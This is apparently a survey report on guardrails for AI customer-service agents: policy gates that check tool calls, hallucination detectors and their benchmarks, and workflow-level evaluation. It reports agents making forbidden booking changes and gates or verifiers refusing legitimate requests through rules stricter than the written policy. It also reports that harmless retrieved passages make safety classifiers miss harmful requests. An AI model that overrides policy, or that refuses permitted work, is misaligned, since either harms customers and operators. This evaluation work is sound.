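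The evidence is weaker for individual models. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in pass^4 runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. Sonnet had the smallest gain, so the team ran it four more times with and without PolicyGuard. Over all eight runs, its average success rate was 4 points higher with PolicyGuard, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

PolicyGuard brought almost no gain outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4, it raised the number of tasks solved in all four runs from 68 to 69 of 114 for the shop and from 22 to 23 of 114 for the phone company.

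Checking its own work helps an assistant less than having a separate verifier check it. When GPT-5.4 had to review each of its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the separate verifier.

### Why Gemini's pass^4 rose while its single-run success did not

With PolicyGuard, Gemini solved six more tasks in all four runs, although its total number of successful runs fell from 140 to 139 out of 200. A task that succeeds in three of its four runs adds three to that total but nothing to pass^4, which counts only tasks solved in all four. Six refusal tasks failed at least once without PolicyGuard, and none did with it.

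PolicyGuard also reduced Gemini's successful runs on change tasks by at least seven, even though the total number of successes stayed about the same. With PolicyGuard, all 96 runs of the refusal tasks succeeded, and the other 43 successes were on change tasks. Without it, at most 90 refusal runs can have succeeded, which leaves at least 50 successes on change tasks. Kang and colleagues report that PolicyGuard did not reduce success on change tasks, which is true of pass^4 but not of Gemini's single runs.

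### Refusing legitimate calls

ToolGuard prevented more legitimate changes than PolicyGuard did. Sonnet completed 13 change tasks in all four runs without a gate, but only 5 with ToolGuard. In the change tasks, ToolGuard blocked 74% to 79% of the calls that would have changed something, compared with 36% to 55% for PolicyGuard. Some of these blocks were justified, for instance because the customer had not yet confirmed. But ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, and the models often retried blindly, whereas PolicyGuard's message usually let them correct the problem in one turn.

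PolicyGuard also refused some valid calls. In one task, a customer answered "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and the verifier blocked the call because the reply was not simply "yes". In another, it told the assistant to offer insurance again, with the price and benefits, although the customer had already declined. Gemini completed both tasks in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but with it completed the first in one run and the second in two.

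Two other systems try to limit such refusals. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs its verifier to apply every condition that the policy states for a function and add none. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the assistant may resubmit a flagged call if it believes the call is correct. After a second flag, it must reply to the customer instead.

A gate's basic rule can also be too broad for the business. The gate in *POLAR* (2026) refuses calls when its software cannot work out how to undo them. With a small model, this raised the average score on airline tasks from 0.351 to 0.462. Scores on shop tasks fell, and *POLAR* suggests this may be because the gate refused legitimate requests. A shop has to carry out many actions that are hard to reverse, so it is better for a gate to ask for confirmation of these actions than to refuse them.

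### Rules compiled from a written policy

Writing rules in code by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract them from the policy. The model can choose only from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", which people prepare in advance along with the code that tests them. For the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it selects that condition and the function that changes flights. The model extracts rules five times, and ordinary code enforces those that appear in at least three attempts.

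The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's messages. Each confirmation from the customer allows only one attempted change.

Yu and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 4 26B five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. They counted violations with a separate set of 16 hand-written rules, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular.

| Airline, 250 runs | No gate | With gate |
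|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Calls the gate refused | – | 226 |
| Success on a single run | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% |

With the gate, the number of calls fell from 353 to 116, and almost all of the drop was in violations. Compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that the gate did not stop the assistant from doing its job.

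That result depends on requiring a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the assistant has announced together, only 36.8% of the calls made without the gate were violations. About 223 calls were compliant, almost twice as many as with the gate. If an airline allows joint confirmations, this gate would refuse many calls the airline wanted.

The higher success rate doesn't settle the question, because an assistant that never changed a booking could succeed on up to 48% of the tasks. By Kang's count, 24 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal. When Yu's team repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the assistant made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so removing the functions that change bookings might have worked about as well.

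The shop tasks give better evidence that a gate can reduce violations without stopping work. The number of changes fell only from 611 to 582, while the share that violated policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, so compliant changes rose from 423 to 542. Success on a single run fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be chance.

Allowing each confirmation to be used only once can also block a legitimate booking. In one run, the customer agreed to a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gate refused the assistant's second attempt. The assistant then apologised and transferred the case to a person instead of asking the customer to confirm again.

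### Faulty rules

A language model that extracts rules from a policy can produce rules that make the service unusable. Yu and colleagues found these examples.

| Written rule | Rule the model extracted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer at the start (shop) | Block every function until the customer is identified | The two functions that identify customers are blocked too, so nobody can log in |
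| Get confirmation before changing a booking (airline) | Require confirmation for eight lookup functions as well | The customer has to approve a check of flight status |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment (phone company) | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | The gate blocks payment requests exactly when they are legitimate |

Simple software can find the first two errors by comparing each rule with the list of functions and their arguments. These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 rules extracted for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate test without them, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work at all. A larger commercial model made the same kinds of error. One of its rules required customers to log in before any of the 14 airline functions could run, but the airline's system has no login function, so the gate would have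 refused every call.

The payment rule passed the software's checks because it was correctly formed. Yu's team found the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An airline could run the same test on its own logs before turning on a gate.

Both tests can miss errors. The benchmark's airline lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin but not change flights. One function handles both changes, and the extracted rule blocked both. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so these refusals counted as correct. Yu's team found at least four of these wrong refusals only by checking refused calls against the full policy and the records. The software can also miss a rule entirely, in which case the gate doesn't enforce it. The extracted airline rules came from only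 six of the policy's eight sections.

PolicyGuard's checklist has similar faults. Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy and found that 34 of the 43 requirements were exact, 8 were partial and 1 was missing. The checklist also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. These errors do less damage in PolicyGuard because the verifier also reads the original policy and can overrule the checklist. When the team removed the policy and made every unmet item block the call, GPT-5.4's success on single runs of the change tasks fell from 44% to 29%.

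An LLM verifier can also accept false facts. In one case, it approved a payment because the assistant wrote that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 difference. The booking system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. Code that read the balance from the customer's record would have caught the error earlier.

### Speed and cost

Yu's team also built an LLM verifier modelled on PolicyGuard and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks.

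| | Rules in code | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls by the gate in 250 runs | 0 | 347 |
| Average length of a run | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Success on a single run | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 32% | 38% |

Runs without a gate took 20.1 seconds on average, and the coded rules took about 3 millionths of a second per decision. Neither difference in success is statistically significant. When the verifier used a model hosted on the team's own servers, its pass^5 dropped to 16%, so an LLM verifier's quality depends heavily on its model.

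Extracting the rules took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model and required only computing time on the team's own servers. These figures exclude the work of writing and testing the list of conditions, which an LLM verifier doesn't need. The list has 34 entries for the airline, shop and phone company.

In Kang's tests, PolicyGuard added 13 seconds to the average task with GPT-5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini. It cost only about 1 or 2 cents more per task. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier for GPT-5.4 removed almost all the delay but lowered pass^4 from 58% to 52%.

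An airline can combine the two methods. Code could check the dates, amounts and ticket types, and a model could judge only whether the customer agreed. A confirmation button would let code check the agreement as well.

### A gate with a mathematical proof

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules from the three τ²-bench policies, and people corrected them. The final set has 45 rules in 583 lines.

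The rules can refer to earlier events. For example, one requires the assistant to look up a booking before changing it. LeanGuard refuses a call if a required fact is missing. A confirmation is valid for one exact call, so a customer's agreement to pay €75 does not authorize a payment of €150.

The team proved that the program allows only calls that satisfy the Lean rules. Like formal checks on the text of answers, the proof does not show that the rules match the written policy. It also assumes that the booking records are correct and that every call passes through the gate.

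The team tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks, and each model ran each task once per setting. Without a gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the team could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the models made none, which follows from its design.

| | No gate | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
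|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs with a breach of the written policy, according to an LLM judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Refused actions that later succeeded properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Task success fell significantly when the gate gave no reason (p = 0.007), but the drop was not significant when the gate named the broken rule and added a hint (p = 0.21). The loss was larger than average in the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even when the gate gave reasons. Two of the rules were stricter than the written policies. One of them let the assistant modify each order only once, which may explain part of the loss in the shop.

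The judge still found breaches with the gate in place. Some violated requirements that nobody had translated into Lean, such as when to transfer a customer to a person. In other cases, the judge had ignored facts that the gate could read from the records.

Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct refused calls automatically. Of 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument value, the software found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction sent a refund to the original payment method. The assistants never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped. A permitted call is not always what the customer wants. In 18 cases, the correction charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, which the customer should have to approve.

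### Training a model to apply written rules

An airline may have rules that nobody has turned into code, and a general-purpose verifier may apply them badly. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) trains a model to apply such rules. The model receives the written policy, the customer's request, the proposed call and the information available before the call runs.

To produce training examples, the team filled in templates to create rules for simulated business software, such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500." A language model wrote requests that would lead to permitted or forbidden calls, and an assistant that had not received the policy proposed the calls. The software then ran each call in the simulation and recorded the result, which helped another model label the call as compliant or not.

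The resulting dataset, PolicyGym, draws its training examples from 698 simulated settings and its test cases from 254 others. In the test cases, every forbidden call uses a function that the policy allows in other circumstances, so a list of banned functions would catch none of them. People reviewed the test labels. The table gives results for settings similar to those in training, then for less similar ones.

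| Method | Forbidden calls got through | Harmless requests blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt, no gate | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as gate, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B as gate, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The first column shows the share of test cases with at least one forbidden call that ran, among cases designed to produce a violation. Training more than halved this share, but it also at least doubled the share of harmless requests that the gate blocked. The trained gate did better in both columns than the policy in the prompt. However, the gate checked fixed calls from an assistant without the policy, while Sonnet could revise its own actions. An airline would probably use both methods together, which the comparison doesn't cover.

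All the test rules came from the same ten kinds of template as the training rules, so the results may not carry over to a real airline's policy. Shang and colleagues also tried the gate on VIOLA, a collection of recorded runs by groups of AI agents. The gate blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 runs that broke no rule. VIOLA's runs average about 15 calls, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a run. A gate with an acceptable false-alarm rate per call may therefore be unusable for an assistant that makes many calls.

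### Breaches spread over several calls

A series of calls can break a rule that no single call breaks. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this failure in multi-step workflows, and one of the four types it identifies is a total that builds up over time. Suppose the airline requires a manager to approve refunds above €200, and the assistant pays one customer €90 three times. A gate that compares each refund with the limit would allow all three. To catch the third, the gate has to add it to the earlier two, so the airline has to state in its policy whether the limit applies to each payment, each booking or each customer.

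A gate also can't detect when the assistant promises a refund but never calls the refund function, because it only checks calls. The airline would still have to compare the assistant's replies with the log of calls.

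## How hallucination detectors perform in comparative tests

A guardrail against hallucination depends on its detector, the part that decides whether to flag an answer. A good detector catches many errors and raises few false alarms, even on documents its makers never tested it on. Several companies and universities have run different detectors on the same answers, and the scores range from no better than guessing to nearly perfect.

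### Seven detectors on questions about medicines

PlaceboBench is a set of 69 questions that health professionals sent to drug information centres, paired with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven language models answered every question, and people marked the parts of the 483 answers that the documents did not support. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports how seven detectors, including the company's own, did on these answers.

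| Detector | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-5.2 as the judge | 62.0% |
| MiniCheck, Google and Microsoft Azure | Between 53.6% and 62.3% |
| Vectara HHEM | 53.6% |

Accuracy here is the share of answers the detector classified correctly. According to Blue Guardrails, flagging every answer would give an accuracy of about 45%, so about 45% of the answers contained a hallucination. Flagging none would therefore give about 55%. AWS's guardrail was only about 7 points better than that, and Vectara's model was slightly worse.

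The way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds probably lowered some of these figures. For AWS, RAGAS and Vectara, the company tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 does not count good answers that a detector correctly passes. On this set, flagging every answer gives an F1 of about 0.62, while flagging none gives 0. A weak detector therefore gets its best F1 by flagging most answers, which lowers its accuracy. If Blue Guardrails had chosen the thresholds for accuracy, none of the three detectors could have scored below about 55%, because a strict enough threshold flags nothing, which is correct for about 55% of the answers.

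Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can make a detector flag most of the good answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, also chose thresholds this way for some detectors. On one dataset, SelfCheckGPT had a recall of 94% but an accuracy of only 36%. These scores imply that it flagged about 77% of the good answers, and that flagging nothing would have been about 82% accurate.

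Azure's result is hard to compare with the rest. Its service could not handle sources of more than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails scored it on only 294 of the 483 answers.

Four of the detectors also locate the unsupported text within an answer. Blue Guardrails' product had an F1 of 92.3% on this task, and the other three had 22% to 24%. Part of that gap may come from how the detectors mark text. MiniCheck classifies whole sentences, so if a person marked only a wrong dose, MiniCheck could at best flag the whole sentence containing it.

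### Companies that win their own tests

Blue Guardrails built the benchmark, ran the competing products and sells the product that won. A company that runs its own test chooses the documents, decides what counts as an error and knows its own settings better than its competitors'. It also has little reason to publish a test it lost. Its product may still be the best of the seven.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* has the same problem. The company's own detector came first with 0.766, followed by MiniCheck (0.752), Microsoft (0.648), Vectara (0.632) and Google (0.496). The scores are labelled only "Metric", so readers cannot work out what a detector that flagged nothing would have scored. The index lists the winner's delay as 4.27 milliseconds, which is far too fast for the large language model it uses, so the unit is probably seconds. If so, the winner took about six times as long as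 MiniCheck for a gain of about 0.015.

A comparison's ties to a vendor can be less obvious. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* compared detectors across six applications that answer questions from retrieved documents. Cleanlab's detector was at or near the top in all six, while some others were close to chance in some of them. The paper lists only a university affiliation, San José State, but Cleanlab published the same study on its own blog, with Ashish Sardana and Jonas Mueller as authors, and the code is in the company's repository.

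*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vectara's hallucination detector, HHEM, often performed poorly. This finding is more convincing because most of the researchers worked at Vectara. They also compared two ways of ranking ten language models by how often they hallucinate. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the ranking based on HHEM put 16 in a different order from the human labels, while the ranking based on FaithJudge, the team's new method, did so for 6. FaithJudge also came first in the detector tests, but that result warrants caution because the team was testing its own method.

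An airline choosing a detector could ask the vendor whether it finished the product before anyone labelled the test answers, and whether it tuned its competitors' products as carefully as its own. With the raw verdicts, the airline could recalculate the scores using a measure of its choice.

### The same detectors on different material

MiniCheck scored 0.752 in Guardrails AI's index and at most 62.3% on PlaceboBench. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every respect. Mozilla.ai, which makes a library for running different guardrails through the same code, has a strict rule for such cases in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. Two scores are comparable only if the tests used the same

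- version of the dataset,
- translation of its labels into "good" and "bad",
- measure,
- method of setting the threshold, and
- testing software.

Mozilla.ai's software enforces the rule by ranking each group's scores separately. It also marks results from guardrails trained on the test's dataset, since those scores are weak evidence of performance on new material.

To test whether a detector works on new material, researchers should change the dataset and keep the other conditions as similar as possible. Tamber and colleagues came close to this by running the same detectors on four collections of human-labeled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

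| Detector, judging whole summaries | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1 | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

The AggreFact summaries come from older models, such as BART and T5, while the other three collections contain summaries by newer language models. MiniCheck and GPT-4o kept their accuracy on RAGTruth and TofuEval, but AlignScore's fell almost to the level of guessing. HHEM did worse on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, even though Vectara had trained it on part of RAGTruth. A detector that does well on one collection may not do well on another, though some detectors are clearly more consistent across collections than others.

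All four detectors did badly on FaithBench, which is deliberately hard. It uses 75 articles chosen because several detectors had disagreed about their summaries. HHEM and GPT-4o were among the detectors used in that selection, so their scores may be unfairly low. MiniCheck was not used in the selection, but its score still fell by 23 points. The drop should usually be smaller on an airline's policy pages, which aren't selected for difficulty.

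FaithJudge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It is an LLM judge that receives nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on the errors in each. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%).

FaithJudge needs people to label other texts based on the same source. That could suit an airline whose customers keep asking about the same few pages, because staff could label some answers about each page and give them to the judge. A new page would have no labelled examples until staff had labelled some answers about it.

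### Invented and natural errors

Researchers often create test cases by telling a language model to write a false answer. This takes less work than searching thousands of real answers for mistakes, but invented errors can be much easier to detect. Chen's team, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, compared detectors on invented errors from the HaluEval dataset and on natural errors, which models had made without being told to. The natural errors came from RAGTruth and the team's own benchmark, TRIVIA+.

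The table shows F1 first, then recall and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rates follow from the team's published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | HaluEval (invented) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled examples | 0.996 (99%, 0.1%) | 0.671 (70%, 9%) | 0.663 (77%, 30%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.825 (87%, 24%) | 0.617 (86%, 21%) | 0.694 (82%, 29%) |

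The trained detector was almost perfect on invented errors but missed 23% to 30% of natural ones. It had probably learned to recognise the style a model uses when told to give a wrong answer. When Chen's team plotted the answers by content and wording, the invented errors were separate from the good answers, but the natural errors overlapped with them.

The judge's F1 also fell from HaluEval to RAGTruth, but the main reason was different. Half of the HaluEval answers were bad, compared with about 18% in RAGTruth, and precision falls when errors are rarer. The judge's recall was nearly the same on both datasets and its false-positive rate was slightly lower on RAGTruth, so it was no worse at telling good answers from bad ones, despite its lower F1.

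The judge caught more than four in five natural errors but also flagged between a fifth and a third of the good answers, which gives a rough idea of what a general-purpose check can do. If 10% of an airline's answers were wrong and the check performed as it did on TRIVIA+, it would flag about three good answers for every bad one. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones may do better.

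Small tests give only a rough estimate of a detector's accuracy. Ermut, in *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, reports that two products correctly classified 91% and 90% of 100 answers to factual questions. Half the answers were correct and half were hallucinated, and each was compared with its source. With 100 answers, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%, so a difference of one answer is too small to show which product is more accurate.

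When the software company Shelf tested Azure's hallucination detector on answers altered to include errors, it measured a recall of only 35%.

### Longer sources

When the source is long, a detector has to search more text for support and ignore more irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues sorted the answers in TRIVIA+ by the length of their source.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
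|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

These are F1 scores, so some of the drop could come from a smaller share of bad answers among those with long sources. But all six detectors the team tested scored lowest on the longest sources. A seventh, which uses a model's attention weights, couldn't process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their sources were too long.

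Source length might explain some of the poor results on PlaceboBench. Azure's limit excluded 39% of the answers, so at least that many had sources longer than 55,000 characters, which is 11 times what Chen's team counted as long. An airline could shorten the source by giving the detector only the passages that the model received instead of whole policy documents.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

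When the airline's assistant adds that London is an hour behind Madrid, the statement is true but missing from the source. PlaceboBench and TRIVIA+ would both count it as a hallucination. Tamber's team left such cases out of its FaithBench scores when annotators had marked them as benign. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* defines a hallucination as any incorrect response, so a true addition would not count. The same detector could therefore gain or lose points for the same verdict, depending on the test.

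Human annotators also mislabel answers. Chen's team trained 18 annotators over two rounds. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels for each item and removed the weakest annotators partway through. Tamber and colleagues found some wrong labels in FaithBench, and its annotators often disagreed about unclear cases.

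Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect detector. If 10% of the labels were wrong, it would score 90%. Blue Guardrails' 94.4% is therefore surprisingly high for such long and technical sources. The PlaceboBench annotators may have been more accurate than Chen's, or the product may use the same definition of an error as the people who labelled the answers. In the second case, it would lose that advantage at a hospital that defines errors differently.

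Tests also differ in whether they judge an answer as a whole or claim by claim. Chen's annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as bad if any sentence was unsupported. The choice also affects detectors' scores. On FaithBench, HHEM scored 52.6% when it judged whole summaries and 66.7% when software first split them into claims. But splitting lowered MiniCheck's average over the four collections from 73.5% to 71.2%, so an airline would have to try both methods.

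### Measures that reward the wrong thing

Many studies label answers with software instead of people. The software compares each answer with a reference answer and counts it as wrong if the two share too few words. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then calculates what share of each text the sequence makes up and combines the two shares with the F1 formula. Researchers often count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

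| Reference answer | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| €75 | The change fee is €75 per leg | 0.25 | Wrong |
| The change fee is €75 | The change fee is €50 | 0.80 | Right |

Both labels in this invented example are mistaken. The first answer is correct but longer than the reference, and the second has the wrong fee in an otherwise identical sentence.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) investigated how much this distorts detectors' scores. It tested detectors based on a model's uncertainty or internal activity, first using ROUGE-L to label which answers were wrong and then using GPT-4o mini. Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, because many of the 200 answers were chosen because their ROUGE-L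 and GPT-4o mini labels differed.

Some detectors lost most of their apparent skill when the judge labeled the answers. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, where guessing gives 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. Semantic entropy was more stable, with its average going from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

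Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, so a detector that simply gives higher scores to long answers will seem to find hallucinations. Simple statistics, such as the average length of a model's answers to a question, matched or beat semantic entropy in some of the tests.

The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, even when GPT-4o mini was the judge. This suits a test of whether a model knows the answer, but it would mislead an airline. A detector could score well by flagging "I don't know", which is often the reply the airline wants.

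### Harmless documents that change a verdict

Material unrelated to an error can also affect a check. In October 2025, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested this on safety checks, which judge whether a message or an answer is harmful, not whether it is true. The researchers gave five guardrail models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia.

Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable model to 24% for the least stable. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, meaning that the guardrail no longer recognised a harmful request. When the guardrails checked answers to these requests, adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts. The researchers examined 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

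One passage had nearly as much effect as ten. More reasoning and a prompt that warned the guardrail about the extra text helped only a little.

The airline can avoid the problem for a safety check on the customer's message by running the check before the software adds any documents. A grounding check needs the documents, so it can't run before they are added. The study did not test grounding checks, but they may have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's test of its own hallucination check, three of four judge models became less accurate when the document store grew.

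### Errors that a model and its checker share

A second language model can check the first only if it detects the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

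Suppose a judge has no source and approves an answer only if it matches the judge's own. Let w be the share of the first model's errors that occur on questions the judge would also get wrong, and a the share of those on which both give the same wrong answer. The judge then approves

w × a

of the first model's errors. If w is 50%, it approves 17% of the errors when a is one third, but 30% when a is 60%.

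Such a judge also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An airline with an old, cheap judge could therefore see more false alarms after upgrading the model being judged.

Choosing a judge from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, because more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they were from different companies. In a larger set of 349 open models, sharing a company added about 7 points to agreement on errors, and sharing a basic design added about 8.

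More recent models show the same pattern in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

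Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but that wouldn't explain why the vote did worse than the best model. Tamber and colleagues found a similar result on FaithBench, where a vote of four judges had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for the best judge alone.

Shared errors can also make a detector look better than it is if researchers use a language model to label the test answers. Chen's team had a language-model judge label the TRIVIA+ answers, and its labels were 74.9% accurate when checked against human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a detector and prompted with a few examples, had an F1 of 0.929 against the judge's labels but 0.692 against the human labels, because it made many of the same mistakes as the judge.

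Combining different methods may work better than adding more judges of the same kind. In their Lund University thesis, *A Comparative Evaluation of Hallucination Detection Methods for RAG Systems*, Larsson and Kutaiba (2026) compared five ways of detecting unsupported answers and found that a combination did better than any of them alone.

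## Measuring the effect of guardrails on a whole workflow

A guardrail's effect is the difference in results between running the same workflow with it and without it. The comparison should cover wrong answers that reach customers, tasks completed, requests declined, delay and cost. A detector's benchmark score doesn't directly measure any of these.

Suppose the airline installs a detector that caught 80% of hallucinations in a published test. The number of wrong answers that reach customers will fall by 80% only if the detector checks every answer, catches errors in them as often as it did in the test, and never triggers a retry that produces another wrong answer. The test score also doesn't measure how many correct answers the detector would keep from customers.

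Counting the answers that pass after revision can also mislead. An and colleagues had a model revise answers that failed a check, for up to ten rounds. When the check was an LLM judge, the share of answers it approved rose from 53.6% to 99.6%. A stricter judge, which combined three calls, rejected more than half of the final answers. The stricter judge also rejects many good answers, but the first judge approved answers to all 14 questions in the data that the source documents do not answer.

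### Amazon's 75% and 99%

In July 2024, AWS announced that its guardrails filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses when a model summarises text or answers from documents. The figure appears in a list of benefits, without a test set, comparison or false-positive rate.

In August 2025, AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its formal-logic checks, again without data or a definition. The paper that An and colleagues first posted that November contains a similar figure, 99.4%, but for what they call soundness, which counts only wrong approvals as errors. In the same test, the service's ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 67% for approving every answer, because it refused to approve most of the valid answers.

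If AWS meant soundness in its announcement, "accuracy" was the wrong word. The test also used artificial errors, which An and colleagues acknowledge may not fully represent the mistakes models make.

### NVIDIA's rise from 75% to 99%

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* compares a workflow with and without guardrails. The company used 215 in-house conversations to test a chatbot that answers questions from company documents, adding three kinds of guardrail one after another.

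| Checks in place | Policy violations detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

The figure in the first row is presumably so high because the model declined many forbidden requests on its own. The checks look for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get round the model's rules) and off-topic requests. None compares an answer with a document, so the rise to 98.9% doesn't show whether the checks reduce fabrication.

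NVIDIA reports the delay but not how many legitimate requests the checks blocked. The gain measured for each check also depends on the order in which NVIDIA added them. Topic control added 9.8 points after the other two checks were in place, but it might have caught many of the violations they caught if NVIDIA had added it first.

### DoorDash's two reductions of 90%

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that helps DoorDash's delivery workers. The paper reports that the chatbot's guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. It does not give the original error rate, the number of answers examined or the number of good answers blocked.

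To save time and money, the guardrail first measures how similar the answer is to the company's help articles. It sends the answer to an LLM judge only if the similarity is too low. An answer that copies a sentence from an article but changes one number could therefore pass without reaching the judge.

Warne, Gong and colleagues reported another 90% reduction at DoorDash in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (January 2026). They measured it in simulated conversations and say it carried over to live ones. This reduction came from a change to the prompt rather than a guardrail. The team had found that raw logs in the prompt confused the model, so they replaced the logs with a structured summary of the case.

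If a company installs a guardrail in the same month as it makes another change that reduces errors, comparing error rates before and after will overstate the guardrail's effect. The company can avoid this by running the workflow with and without the guardrail at the same time.

### A high score that a useless check could reach

OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) shows developers how to build and test an LLM judge. GPT-4o wrote five company policies and 50 customer conversations, then checked the assistant's replies sentence by sentence. The judge had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and OpenAI concludes that the guardrail accurately identifies hallucinations.

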